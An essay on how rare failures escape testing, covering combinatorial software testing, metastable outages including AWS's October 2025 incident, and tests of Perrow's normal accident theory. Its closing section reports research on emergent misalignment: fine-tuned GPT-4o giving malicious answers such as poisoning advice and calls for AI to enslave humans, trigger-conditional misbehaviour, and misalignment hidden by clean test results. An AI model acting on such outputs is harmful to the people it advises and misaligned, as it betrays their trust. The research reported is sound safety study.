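The number of tests grows slowly as settings are added. With 34 switches there are about 17 billion combinations, and 33 tests cover every triple. With 1,000 switches, a tester could even toss a coin for each setting. Each form of a triple then has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in any one test, and after 200 tests the expected number still missing is

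8 × 166,167,000 × (7/8)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

So 200 careless tests would almost certainly include all 166 million triples in every form.

Testing by coin toss works for settings but not for broken parts. In a chemical plant with 1,000 parts, each test would break about 500 at once, and the first few breakages would hide the effects of the rest. If each test breaks only ten parts, it covers 120 triples of broken parts, so covering every triple takes at least about 1.4 million tests.

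Testing combinations of values can also miss faults that depend on continuous quantities. The manual's example is code that fails only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A tester who tries only pressures of 20 and 50 will never see the fault, however many combinations she covers. She must also know the correct result of every test to recognise a wrong one.

### Counting the conditions

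Covering every triple is useful only if triples cause most failures. NIST researchers began to study this in 1999 by counting the conditions that had to hold at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, went through 329 error reports from a large NASA data system that was still under development. They compared these with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 manual adds network security products and an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which researchers had planted errors. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions:

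| Conditions | Medical devices | NASA system | Server | Browser | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 68 | 42 | 29 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 | 97 | 93 | 70 | 76 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 | 99 | 98 | 89 | 95 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

None of the failures studied needed more than six conditions. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors where safety matters. But its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, warns that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

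The medical figures are the weakest. Only 109 of the 342 recalls gave enough information to count the conditions, and the other 233 may include the failures that nobody could fully explain. Every column except collision avoidance also includes only failures that somebody encountered. A fault that needs ten particular on/off settings turns up in about one random run in 1,000, so few people will report it. The manual suggests that testing and use remove the easy faults first and leave the complicated ones. The network security products fit that idea but the medical devices don't, although both were already on the market.

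Rare faults trouble ordinary users less and are missing from the reports because they seldom occur, but their rarity is little help to an analyst who has to rule out a disaster.

### Faults in the error handling

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems that store or process data across many computers. They counted the events needed to cause each failure, such as writing a file or restarting a machine, rather than the settings. One event was enough for 23% of the failures, two for another 50% and three for another 17%, so 90% needed no more than three. Nearly all the failures (98%) could occur on three computers or fewer, although the systems often run on thousands.

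One failure involved a file system that keeps several copies of all its data. A user uploaded some data and then added to it, and somebody started a second storage machine, all of which are routine events. The system's list of pending tasks still referred to the data by its old version number, so the first machine did not copy it to the second, and the only copy remained at risk.

In 88% of the failures that needed more than one event, the order of the events mattered, and covering arrays of settings don't capture order. The events also had to be specific, such as a write to one particular block of data. These projects had already been tested thoroughly, including with random fault injection, and Yuan and colleagues think too many possibilities remain to search by starting the system and trying things.

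Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their data or couldn't use the system. In all but four of these, the software detected an initial error that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. About a third of the 48 came from trivial mistakes in error handlers, the code that should deal with an error. Some handlers were empty, and one that took down a cluster of 4,000 computers contained a "TODO" comment where the remedy should have been. Another 23% of the 48 would have come to light the first time anybody ran the handler.

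Yuan's group wrote a program called Aspirator to look for the trivial mistakes. It would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems it could analyse. It also found 121 new bugs in nine widely used systems, taking less than 15 seconds per system.

An error handler is a safety device, so the finding supports Perrow's worry about safeguards, but it weakens his view that nobody could have found the problem. A programmer can check what a handler does when it is triggered without foreseeing which strange sequence of events will trigger it. About a third of the catastrophic failures were harder to catch than this. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that nearly every block of data it read was corrupt, and the system accepted the reports and treated good data as corrupt for everyone.

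The sample over-represents failures that people could explain, because each came from a report that the developers had confirmed and resolved. It also covers only one family of software.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Kuhn and colleagues noted in 2004 that testing every small combination is nearly as good as testing everything only if the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. It often does, and timing can matter too. In Yuan's sample, 51 of the 198 failures didn't always happen when the same events came in the same order, because they also depended on timing. In *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) call simple, usually repeatable bugs Bohrbugs and those with at least one indirect cause Mandelbugs.

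*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes a kind of failure that can occur with no broken hardware, wrong setting or bug. For example, a server might be able to answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 750. If a customer's app gets no answer within a second, it sends the request once more. If the server freezes for a minute, a queue builds up, every answer comes too late, and every app sends its request twice, so 1,500 requests arrive each second. When the server recovers, it can still answer only 1,000 a second, so the queue keeps growing and answers stay late until engineers turn away more than a third of the customers.

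At 450 requests a second, the same freeze would have been harmless, because the doubled load would be only 900 and the queue would clear. Between 500 and 1,000, the server looks healthy but is vulnerable to a freeze. A tester who froze it on a quiet night would see it recover and conclude that it was safe.

This failure takes only three conditions: a freeze, a load above 500 requests per second before it, and apps that retry. The difficulty is knowing to vary the load before the freeze and to keep watching after the freeze ends. Bronson and colleagues say that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable, as retrying is here. They would treat the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the cause, since many triggers can start the same loop. Brooker (2021), who writes a blog on distributed systems, says that their list of triggers is far from complete.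 Public incident reports describe at least 21 failures of this type, most commonly lasting four to ten hours.

Bronson and colleagues left open how to build systems that resist metastable failures nobody has seen yet. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) makes some progress by combining queueing formulas, simulation and small working imitations of a service to predict when the service will be vulnerable. The method was demonstrated on a simple example, so it isn't yet clear how well it works on a service with hundreds of parts.

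### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers using the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* starts with the automatic system that maintains the database's entries in DNS, the internet's address book.

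A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines customers should reach. Three others, the Enactors, each pick up the latest plan and put it into effect. Any one Enactor can do the job alone, in case the others fail. Before starting, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the one in use.

1. One Enactor ran into unusual delays and worked slowly through its plan.
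2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly put one of them into effect.
3. The second Enactor then started its clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than its own.
4. At that moment the slow Enactor put its old plan into effect over the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now long out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. The database had no address, and the system was left in a state that no Enactor could repair.

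Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the region's problems lasted until 2:20 p.m.

AWS also rents out virtual computers. The programs that manage the physical machines hold a lease on each one and renew it every few minutes using the database. During the outage the leases ran out. When the database came back, the programs tried to renew them all, but there were so many that leases expired again before the work was done, and each failed attempt was added to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the programs, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease. Automatic checks then took healthy equipment out of service because a backlog of network settings made newly started machines look faulty.

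The lease problem continued long after the address fault that started it, which fits the description of a metastable failure, though AWS doesn't use that term. The address fault needed only two Enactors and a delay. AWS calls it an unlikely interaction, and it was rare, but a check that goes out of date before the program acts on it is a familiar mistake in software that does several things at once. Yuan's group found 13 failures in their sample in which one task interfered with another during a step that should have been indivisible, and they had to insert artificial delays to reproduce some of them.

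An analyst could instead have asked when deleting a plan is dangerous. One obvious answer is when the plan is in use, and a rule against deleting plans in use would have worked whatever the timing. The lease collapse was harder to foresee on paper because it depended on how many machines needed a lease at once. AWS is adding tests of the lease recovery procedure to its existing large-scale tests.

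### Three million clean runs

If nobody knows which conditions to combine, a tester can simply run the system many times and see whether it fails. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that an event happens less than once in a million runs, she needs about three million runs without a failure. At one run a minute, that takes nearly six years, or 50 hours on a thousand machines. If one run fails, she needs about 4.7 million. Similarly, 300 reactor-years without a core melt show only that melts happen less than about once in 100 reactor-years, which is why the Lewis committee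 could learn so little from the industry's record.

The 13 tests in the word processor's covering array rule out every fault that three or fewer settings reliably trigger, unless another setting hides it. Thirteen clean random runs, by contrast, would be consistent with a failure rate of about 20%. The array relies on an assumption about how faults arise, whereas the 3/n bound instead requires runs that are independent and resemble real use. Boeing's 150,000 inflations of a single new fuselage section met neither requirement.

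### From software to plants

NIST's software percentages don't apply to a reactor. Software has a list of inputs, so one can usually count the conditions that caused a failure. At Three Mile Island the count could be three, four or a dozen, depending on whether one includes the closed valves, the hot pipe and the late printer. Even for software, Kuhn and colleagues wanted many more studies before anyone extended the method to other classes of program.

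The software results weaken the argument from the number of possible combinations. Even among a billion combinations, an analyst may be able to foresee the dangerous ones if most of them involve only a few conditions. Some of the accidents described earlier seem to have involved only a few. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, for example, required a jolt and a stored record. But these accidents are famous cases, not a representative sample, and investigators may stop looking once they have two or three causes that fit.

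Conditions in a plant also last longer than the inputs to a program. The misleading light and the rule about the pressuriser were in place before the accident at Three Mile Island began. That morning, the accident required only a loss of feedwater and the failure of a type of valve that had often failed before. Multiplying the chances of all the conditions as if they were separate coincidences makes such an accident look far rarer than it is. Because some conditions last, an analyst can also look for them one at a time, as Reason advised.

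Organisations are even less like the software that NIST studied. A program given the same inputs in the same order usually does the same thing. Karrasch might have answered Walters differently in his office than at the water cooler, but nobody can repeat that conversation with one condition changed to find out.

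## Do complexity and tight coupling predict accidents?

Perrow's theory predicts that systems with hidden interactions and little slack will have more system accidents than other systems. This prediction doesn't depend on counting the conditions behind each failure. To test it, researchers have to score systems on both properties, count their system accidents separately, and see whether the systems that score high on both have more of them.

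In a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, which Leveson and colleagues quote in full, Perrow admits that he may have placed industries on his chart of complexity and coupling partly from "a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". For example, if air traffic control has few accidents, he might decide that it "must" be loosely coupled and then look for evidence. He saw no way to avoid this, because he had developed the chart from the cases it describes. Someone would have to test it on other systems, with stricter concepts, and try moving the systems he had already placed.

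### The chart against the record

Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons, aircraft and military early warning in the corner for complex, tightly coupled systems. Leveson and colleagues reply that no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident in over 60 years, and that airlines have a remarkably low accident rate. Manufacturing sits low on the chart, yet oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Mining, which Perrow also places fairly low, has many accidents too.

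The refineries are a poor example for their case. Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately from "most manufacturing" and puts them in the same corner as aircraft, so he would expect a high accident rate there. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, says oil and gas has by far the most severe chemical accidents of any industry worldwide. That is a count for a huge industry, not a rate per plant, but it gives some support to Perrow's expectation.

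The weapons record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk stayed constant, 60 years without an accidental detonation show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one every 20 years (by the 3/n rule), which is not reassuring. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so their good record is much less likely to be luck.

Mining counts against the theory only if the theory is about accidents in general. Perrow regards most accidents as component failures, and his *Accidents, Normal* describes these as the common pattern in mining. A hypothetical mine might have 200 accidents a year, all component failures, while a chemical plant has 40, including four system accidents. The mine is more dangerous, but both cases fit the theory. This is a fair defence, but testing it would again require sorting accidents by what people had expected.

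On aviation, Perrow answers that almost all the systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have become more linear or more loosely coupled. His example is the jet engine, which is simpler than the piston engine it replaced. An engineer can confirm from the drawings that it is simpler, without looking at crash figures. But if a system is reclassified as more linear or more loosely coupled whenever its accident rate falls, no accident record could count against the theory.

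### Likelihood of what?

Leveson and colleagues object, more basically, that the chart compares systems that can do very different amounts of harm. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and the chart considers only likelihood. Perrow regards the transformation of materials as a mark of high-risk systems, and he explains the safety of bakeries, which also transform materials, by their linear interactions. Leveson's group replies that however complex a bakery was, it would not explode, because it handles no poison and little energy. A comparison makes sense only between systems with similar hazards.

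The comparison also makes sense only between actual designs. The chart gives a whole industry one position, although engineers can build the same kind of plant in different ways. *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005), an MIT doctoral thesis, mentions pebble-bed reactors, whose designers meant them to be less complex and less tightly coupled than ordinary boiling-water reactors. The chart would put both in the same position, as nuclear plants.

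Rating the complexity and coupling of even one system is difficult. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* attempts this for the railway at Åsta in Norway, where two trains collided. Railway traffic changes from minute to minute, but anyone who knows how the points are set can predict which track a train will take, so the interactions seem linear. The signal relays were less predictable because they didn't always react at once, and a signal could briefly show green when it should have been red. The coupling was tight because trains on a single track can't swerve to avoid each other. SINTEF could not make a strong case that the collision was a system accident, since a single error was enough to cause it.

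SINTEF suggests that complexity and coupling can both change during a crisis. Before the blow-out on the Snorre A platform, the planners considered the well somewhat complex and the operation itself not particularly so. Once gas was coming up through the sea, a supply ship bringing drilling mud might have ignited it. The crew needed the main power supply to pump mud into the well, but had shut it down to avoid igniting the gas. A rater would have scored the platform as moderately complex the day before and extremely complex the day after. If these properties do change, anyone who scores a system after its accident is likely to repeat Perrow's circularity.

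Perrow defines complexity partly by what people find unfamiliar, so, as Marais points out, a system's complexity must fall as its operators learn. The same equipment would score as more complex with a new crew than with an experienced one.

### Scoring refineries

Studying a single industry avoids some of these problems. Refineries all handle hot, flammable liquids and gases, but they differ in size and layout. Frederick Wolf and Berniker published a test of Perrow's classification in the petroleum industry in 1999. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow welcomed it as measuring both complexity and coupling effectively and supporting the theory. Wolf developed the work in a doctoral dissertation in 2000 and in later articles.

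Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. Each process has control points, and at each point there are quantities to watch, such as temperature, pressure and flow. He estimated how many states each quantity could be in and multiplied the numbers together:

C = Q₁ × Q₂ × Q₃ × … × Q_N

Sammarco (2005) explains in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* that C, the index of complexity, is the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Q₁ is the number of states of the first quantity, and N is the number of quantities in the whole refinery.

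If a process has three control points, and the temperature, pressure and flow at each can be low, normal or high, it has nine quantities and 3⁹ = 19,683 possible states. Two such processes together have about 387 million states, and three have 7.6 trillion. Wolf judged coupling by how the refinery ran. He classed continuous processes as tightly coupled, because their steps come in a fixed order with little slack, and batch processes as more loosely coupled.

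The dissertation covered 36 refineries between 1992 and 1997. Those that were complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, and more fires and explosions. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Wolf calls the article's test "robust" and says there had been very few such tests since Perrow's book appeared in 1984.

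The result fits the theory, but it could also arise because some refineries have more equipment that can leak. If every quantity has three possible states, C is 3^N, so ranking refineries by C is the same as ranking them by N, the number of quantities they have to monitor. A refinery with twice as many control points probably has about twice as many valves, pumps and joints. If each part leaks at the same rate, that refinery will have about twice as many leaks, even without any unexpected interactions. Adjusting for the amount of oil each refinery processes would only partly correct for this, because refineries with equal output can have very different amounts of equipment.

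The index also counts the states a refinery could be in without measuring whether the operators could see or understand them, which was Perrow's main concern. Two refineries with the same instruments would get the same score even if one had a clear control room and the other had a misleading light like the one at Three Mile Island.

### Money and slack

Wolf then turned to coupling in *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), which covered 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He counted accidental releases large enough that companies had to report them, and found a statistically significant relationship between that count and the resources available to the refinery (p = 0.01). If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in 100. The p-value does not show how many releases extra money would prevent.

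Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as from the process. A refinery short of money may keep fewer spare pumps and fewer people on shift, and put off maintenance shutdowns. This adds to Perrow's account the idea that managers can change coupling without rebuilding the plant. It also agrees with Leveson's view that designers and managers choose much of a system's coupling.

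A related study of 70 refineries over the same years, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, took complexity and coupling into account and still found that resources were related to releases. Resources were also related to the rate of worker injuries, which makes it harder to explain the whole effect by Perrow's theory. Most workplace injuries are presumably falls, burns and crushed fingers, which don't need hidden interactions. A refinery short of money may simply be worse run in many ways, as Hopkins would expect. Surprisingly, the study found no significant relationship between either outcome and capital spending on health, safety and the environment.

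The injury figures may also be misleading. Perrow mentions that petrochemical companies had been giving their most dangerous maintenance work to contractors with inexperienced, badly paid staff, whose deaths appeared in a different industry's statistics. A refinery that did this could look safer in the statistics while becoming more dangerous.

Sammarco notes that Wolf's index can't be applied outside refineries and that the outcomes cover a narrow range of accidents. The choice of outcome matters most here, because counting releases gives the same weight to a leak from a corroded pipe that an inspector had already marked for replacement and to a release that nobody understood.

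### Sagan's near misses

Sagan tried to test the theory without an index. He asked whether Perrow or the high-reliability researchers better explained accidents and near misses in the history of American nuclear weapons, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He thought this was a tough test for normal accident theory, presumably because the weapons had never caused the disaster it predicts. He concluded that Perrow's explanation was better, although he had believed otherwise at the start.

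According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan found that training was ineffective and that the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, or drew lessons that made things worse. The interests of particular groups, pressure for results and "macho" values took priority over safety. He also stressed that people in such organisations can deal with only a limited amount of uncertainty at once.

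These findings count against the high-reliability researchers' view that organisations can learn to put safety first. They are weaker evidence that complexity and coupling predict accidents. Sagan studied one system, so he couldn't compare it with a loosely coupled one, and rivalry and poor learning occur in all sorts of organisations.

Leveson and colleagues add that both sides can cite the same record as evidence. Believers in normal accidents read Sagan's cases as proof of how close the country came to disaster, while admirers of reliable organisations read them as proof of how well its defences held. More cases of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. If 30 near misses had depended on one last safeguard and it had held every time, the 3/n rule would still allow it a failure rate of one in ten.

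A researcher could sort near misses by what kept them from becoming accidents, ideally without knowing which theory each classification would favour. This would help because a lock that blocks an unauthorised launch will probably work next time, whereas an officer who happened to pick up the right telephone may not be there.

### The year 2000

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these programs would misread the date on 1 January 2000 and all fail at once. Anyone who believed that the world's computers formed one complex, tightly coupled system had reason to expect a disaster.

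Perrow writes that many things did fail, including cash machines, credit card systems, traffic lights and many power plants, but the failures stayed isolated. He gives much of the credit to the huge effort to repair programs beforehand and to the people watching for trouble on the night. But he also concludes in *Accidents, Normal* that the world is "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He says his theory suits single systems whose parts are tightly connected, such as one plant or one aircraft. The connections between such systems can be looser, more like a web with many paths, so people find unplanned ways around a failure.

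This resembles the reasoning he warned against in his footnote, since he is judging coupling by the absence of a catastrophe. It is better in one respect, because some failures did happen and people could see that they didn't spread. But systems had been repaired and people were watching closely, so it is hard to say how much was due to slack. Failures might have spread if there had been many more of them, or if they had come on an ordinary night. Comparing countries that had repaired their systems thoroughly with countries that had done little would tell us more.

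### A light switch that surprises people

Sammarco, an electrical engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, came closer to measuring surprise. He worked on computerised mining machines, some of which had moved unexpectedly and injured or killed people. In 2005 he could find only one earlier attempt to turn Perrow's theory into measurements, by Wolf.

His experiment used something harmless, a simulated system for controlling the lights in an office. It dimmed the lights when the sun came out and changed them when the room was empty, and people could override it with buttons. He made two versions, one more complex than the other. Thirty-two volunteers carried out three tasks with each version, half of them in one order and half in another, and then rated the system from 1 to 5. Observers who didn't know the purpose of the research took notes, which counted for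 30% of the scores. These are the median ratings for the three tasks:

| | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.42, 2.50, 2.64 | 4.38, 4.67, 4.95 |
| Easy to observe | 3.79, 3.99, 4.14 | 4.38, 4.60, 5.00 |
| Easy to use | 3.75, 4.00, 4.04 | 4.67, 4.50, 4.25 |

Complexity made the system somewhat harder to observe and use, but much harder to predict. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Sammarco excluded four volunteers who gave almost every question the top mark when the observers' notes suggested much lower ratings. Excluding them may have widened the gaps a little, but four people are unlikely to account for a difference of about two points.

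He also tried to find out what made the system confusing. He drew each version as a diagram with arrows from each variable to the ones it depends on, and calculated 15 measures of the diagram's complexity. Five were related to the ratings. The number of independent paths through the diagram had the strongest correlation, 0.54 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The other four had correlations of about 0.3.

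Sammarco warns that these numbers can't predict outcomes and that his results may not generalise, because he tested one system on a fairly uniform group of volunteers, most of them in technical jobs. He measured three of the 13 features on Perrow's lists, all signs of complexity, so the experiment did not test coupling. It also tested operators rather than analysts. The volunteers had only a few minutes of instruction, while the person who wrote the rules could have worked out what the lights would do.

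### More accidents, or stranger ones

The refinery studies give some support to the claim that complex, hard-pressed plants have more accidents. Perrow's more distinctive claim is that such plants have more accidents that nobody could have anticipated, and counting releases can't test that.

A better outcome measure may already exist. Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues (2012), in *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, call an accident "atypical" if common methods of risk assessment would not have considered it credible. Their example is the accident at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, on 11 December 2005. A researcher could compare the hazard analysis each refinery had on file with the accidents that followed, and count those it omitted.

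Suppose a group of simple refineries had 100 releases in some period, five of which were missing from the hazard analyses. If an equal number of complex refineries had 200 releases with ten missing, the unlisted share would still be 5%, and the extra releases might only reflect the plants' size. If 40 were missing, the share would be 20%. Perrow's theory could explain that increase, but a larger number of leaky valves could not. The researcher would still have to ask whether the analysts could have listed those 40, because a team analysing a larger refinery may have run out of time.

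## Does emergent behaviour in trained networks strengthen the argument?

A team analysing a refinery has drawings that show what each valve is for, even if it runs out of time to study them all, but no such drawings exist for a trained neural network. A follower of Perrow might therefore expect networks to produce more unforeseen hazards than industrial plants do. Anyone can examine that expectation on a single model, before groups of AI agents start to affect one another.

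### Numbers that nobody chose

A neural network is a long calculation. It multiplies its input by numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces some of them with zero, and repeats this through many layers. In a large language model, the input is text in numerical form and the output is a probability for each possible next word. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation, but a training program sets the weights, of which there are billions:

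1. The program runs the network on some existing text to get probabilities for the next word.
2. It calculates an error score, usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. The score is 4.6 if p was 1% and 0.7 if p was 50%.
3. For every weight, it works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the score, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction.
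4. It repeats this with new text a great many times.

Nobody decides that a particular weight should help with grammar or arithmetic. After the initial training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as helpful and harmless answers to questions.

This makes the usual methods of hazard analysis hard to apply. An FMEA cannot list the ways a weight might fail, because a weight has no specification, and a HAZOP team cannot look for deviations from intent, because no layer has a stated intent.

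Researchers can partly recover a list of parts after a network is trained. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a mixture of a few "features" from a long list. The list for GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, had 2.1 million features. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These labels may not carry over from one model to the next, because two models can use the same components for different purposes, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns.

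### Six thousand pieces of bad code

The best-known surprise of this kind came in February 2025 from Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they wanted to know how much language models could report about their own tendencies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked the model to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself a score of 40 out of 100.

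That score made the researchers curious, so they questioned the model further. It refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but it gave malicious answers to some harmless questions. One answer about a tiresome husband recommended muffins laced with antifreeze, and others praised Nazis or proposed that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of the answers were clearly malicious on a selection of questions, and 5.9% were on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers called the model's behaviour emergent misalignment.

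To find the cause, they changed the training data one feature at a time. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports these results:

| Fine-tuning data | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | Many |
| 500 distinct examples of insecure code | Few |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user had requested for teaching | None |
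| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger is present |

The comparison with secure code shows that the flaws mattered, not just the practice at writing programs. The teaching version suggests that the purpose implied by a request also matters. The team also compared their model with a "jailbroken" one, trained not to refuse harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused far more of those requests but gave worse answers to harmless ones, so it had not simply lost its safeguards.

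In a survey run before the results were published, AI safety researchers rated how surprising various experimental results would be, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising. This is better evidence than most of what exists for industrial accidents, because the researchers didn't yet know the outcome. It is still weaker than a forecast, because someone who finds a described result surprising might have given it a fair chance of happening if asked beforehand.

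### Rival explanations

Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. It also appeared when they trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which provides only a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. Because a score carries very little information, they suspect that training drew on something the model already contained.

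Their candidate explanation is a "persona". A model trained on a vast amount of human writing learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. On this account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the imitation of villains, because that lowers the error score, and this also strengthens their other habits. One feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially raising it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in open models to web pages about villains and domination.

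*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning wearing away earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this is not the full explanation. They ran the same experiments on a version of GPT-4o without training to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version.

Another puzzle is why the model doesn't learn only to write bad code. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment.

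Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They think the effect is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that resemble the training data. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data without altering its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into program code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

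The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because they reported the layer of the network that gave the best result and averaged the questions in groups of up to 20. Both choices tend to raise the figure. Their argument against personas also has an exception. They reason that instructing a model to be evil should produce bad answers regardless of distance, and on average it did. But for Olmo, one of the four models they tested, the instruction gave a correlation of −0.66, as strong as the one from fine-tuning.

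### Does it happen every time?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping early often avoided it. They also found that larger models were more susceptible.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and saw no clear link with size. They scored susceptibility as the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that fine-tuning used up:

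(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of bad answers rose from 20% to 60%, its score would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes are doubtful, because Ministral also became less competent, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have left much of Qwen's unusual design unchanged. On the eight questions that most studies use, the insecure-code versions of these models averaged 0.00, although their answers to other questions had become more discriminatory.

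Reversing the effect is not straightforward either. Wang and colleagues restored normal answers with only 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery in another model, then noticed that their safe examples were much longer than their risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

Some apparent recoveries may also have hidden the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a malicious answer when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when asked the same about a *fishing* trip. GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat gave malicious answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, even when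 90% of the examples were insecure code. An instruction to write the answer inside a Python template raised that to 25%. A later model, GPT-4.1, showed the same weakness in the teaching version of the original experiment, giving malicious answers when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

Quick fixes and clean test results therefore can't show that a model is sound. But the disagreement over which models are susceptible also weakens the claim that training inevitably produces such surprises, since many models seem to change little on the usual questions.

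### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Before Betley's experiment, researchers who argued about unpredictable networks mostly argued about abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could therefore predict it "by simply extrapolating" from smaller models, they wrote in a passage quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, notes that Wei's group listed 137 such abilities, including kinds of reasoning that nobody had designed.

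In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives no credit for a partly correct one. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. With invented figures for six models of increasing size:

| Chance of each digit being right | Chance of the whole answer being right |
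|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 sums, each of the two smallest models would probably get none right. An analyst who counted correct digits could have foreseen the improvement and estimated when models would start getting whole answers right.

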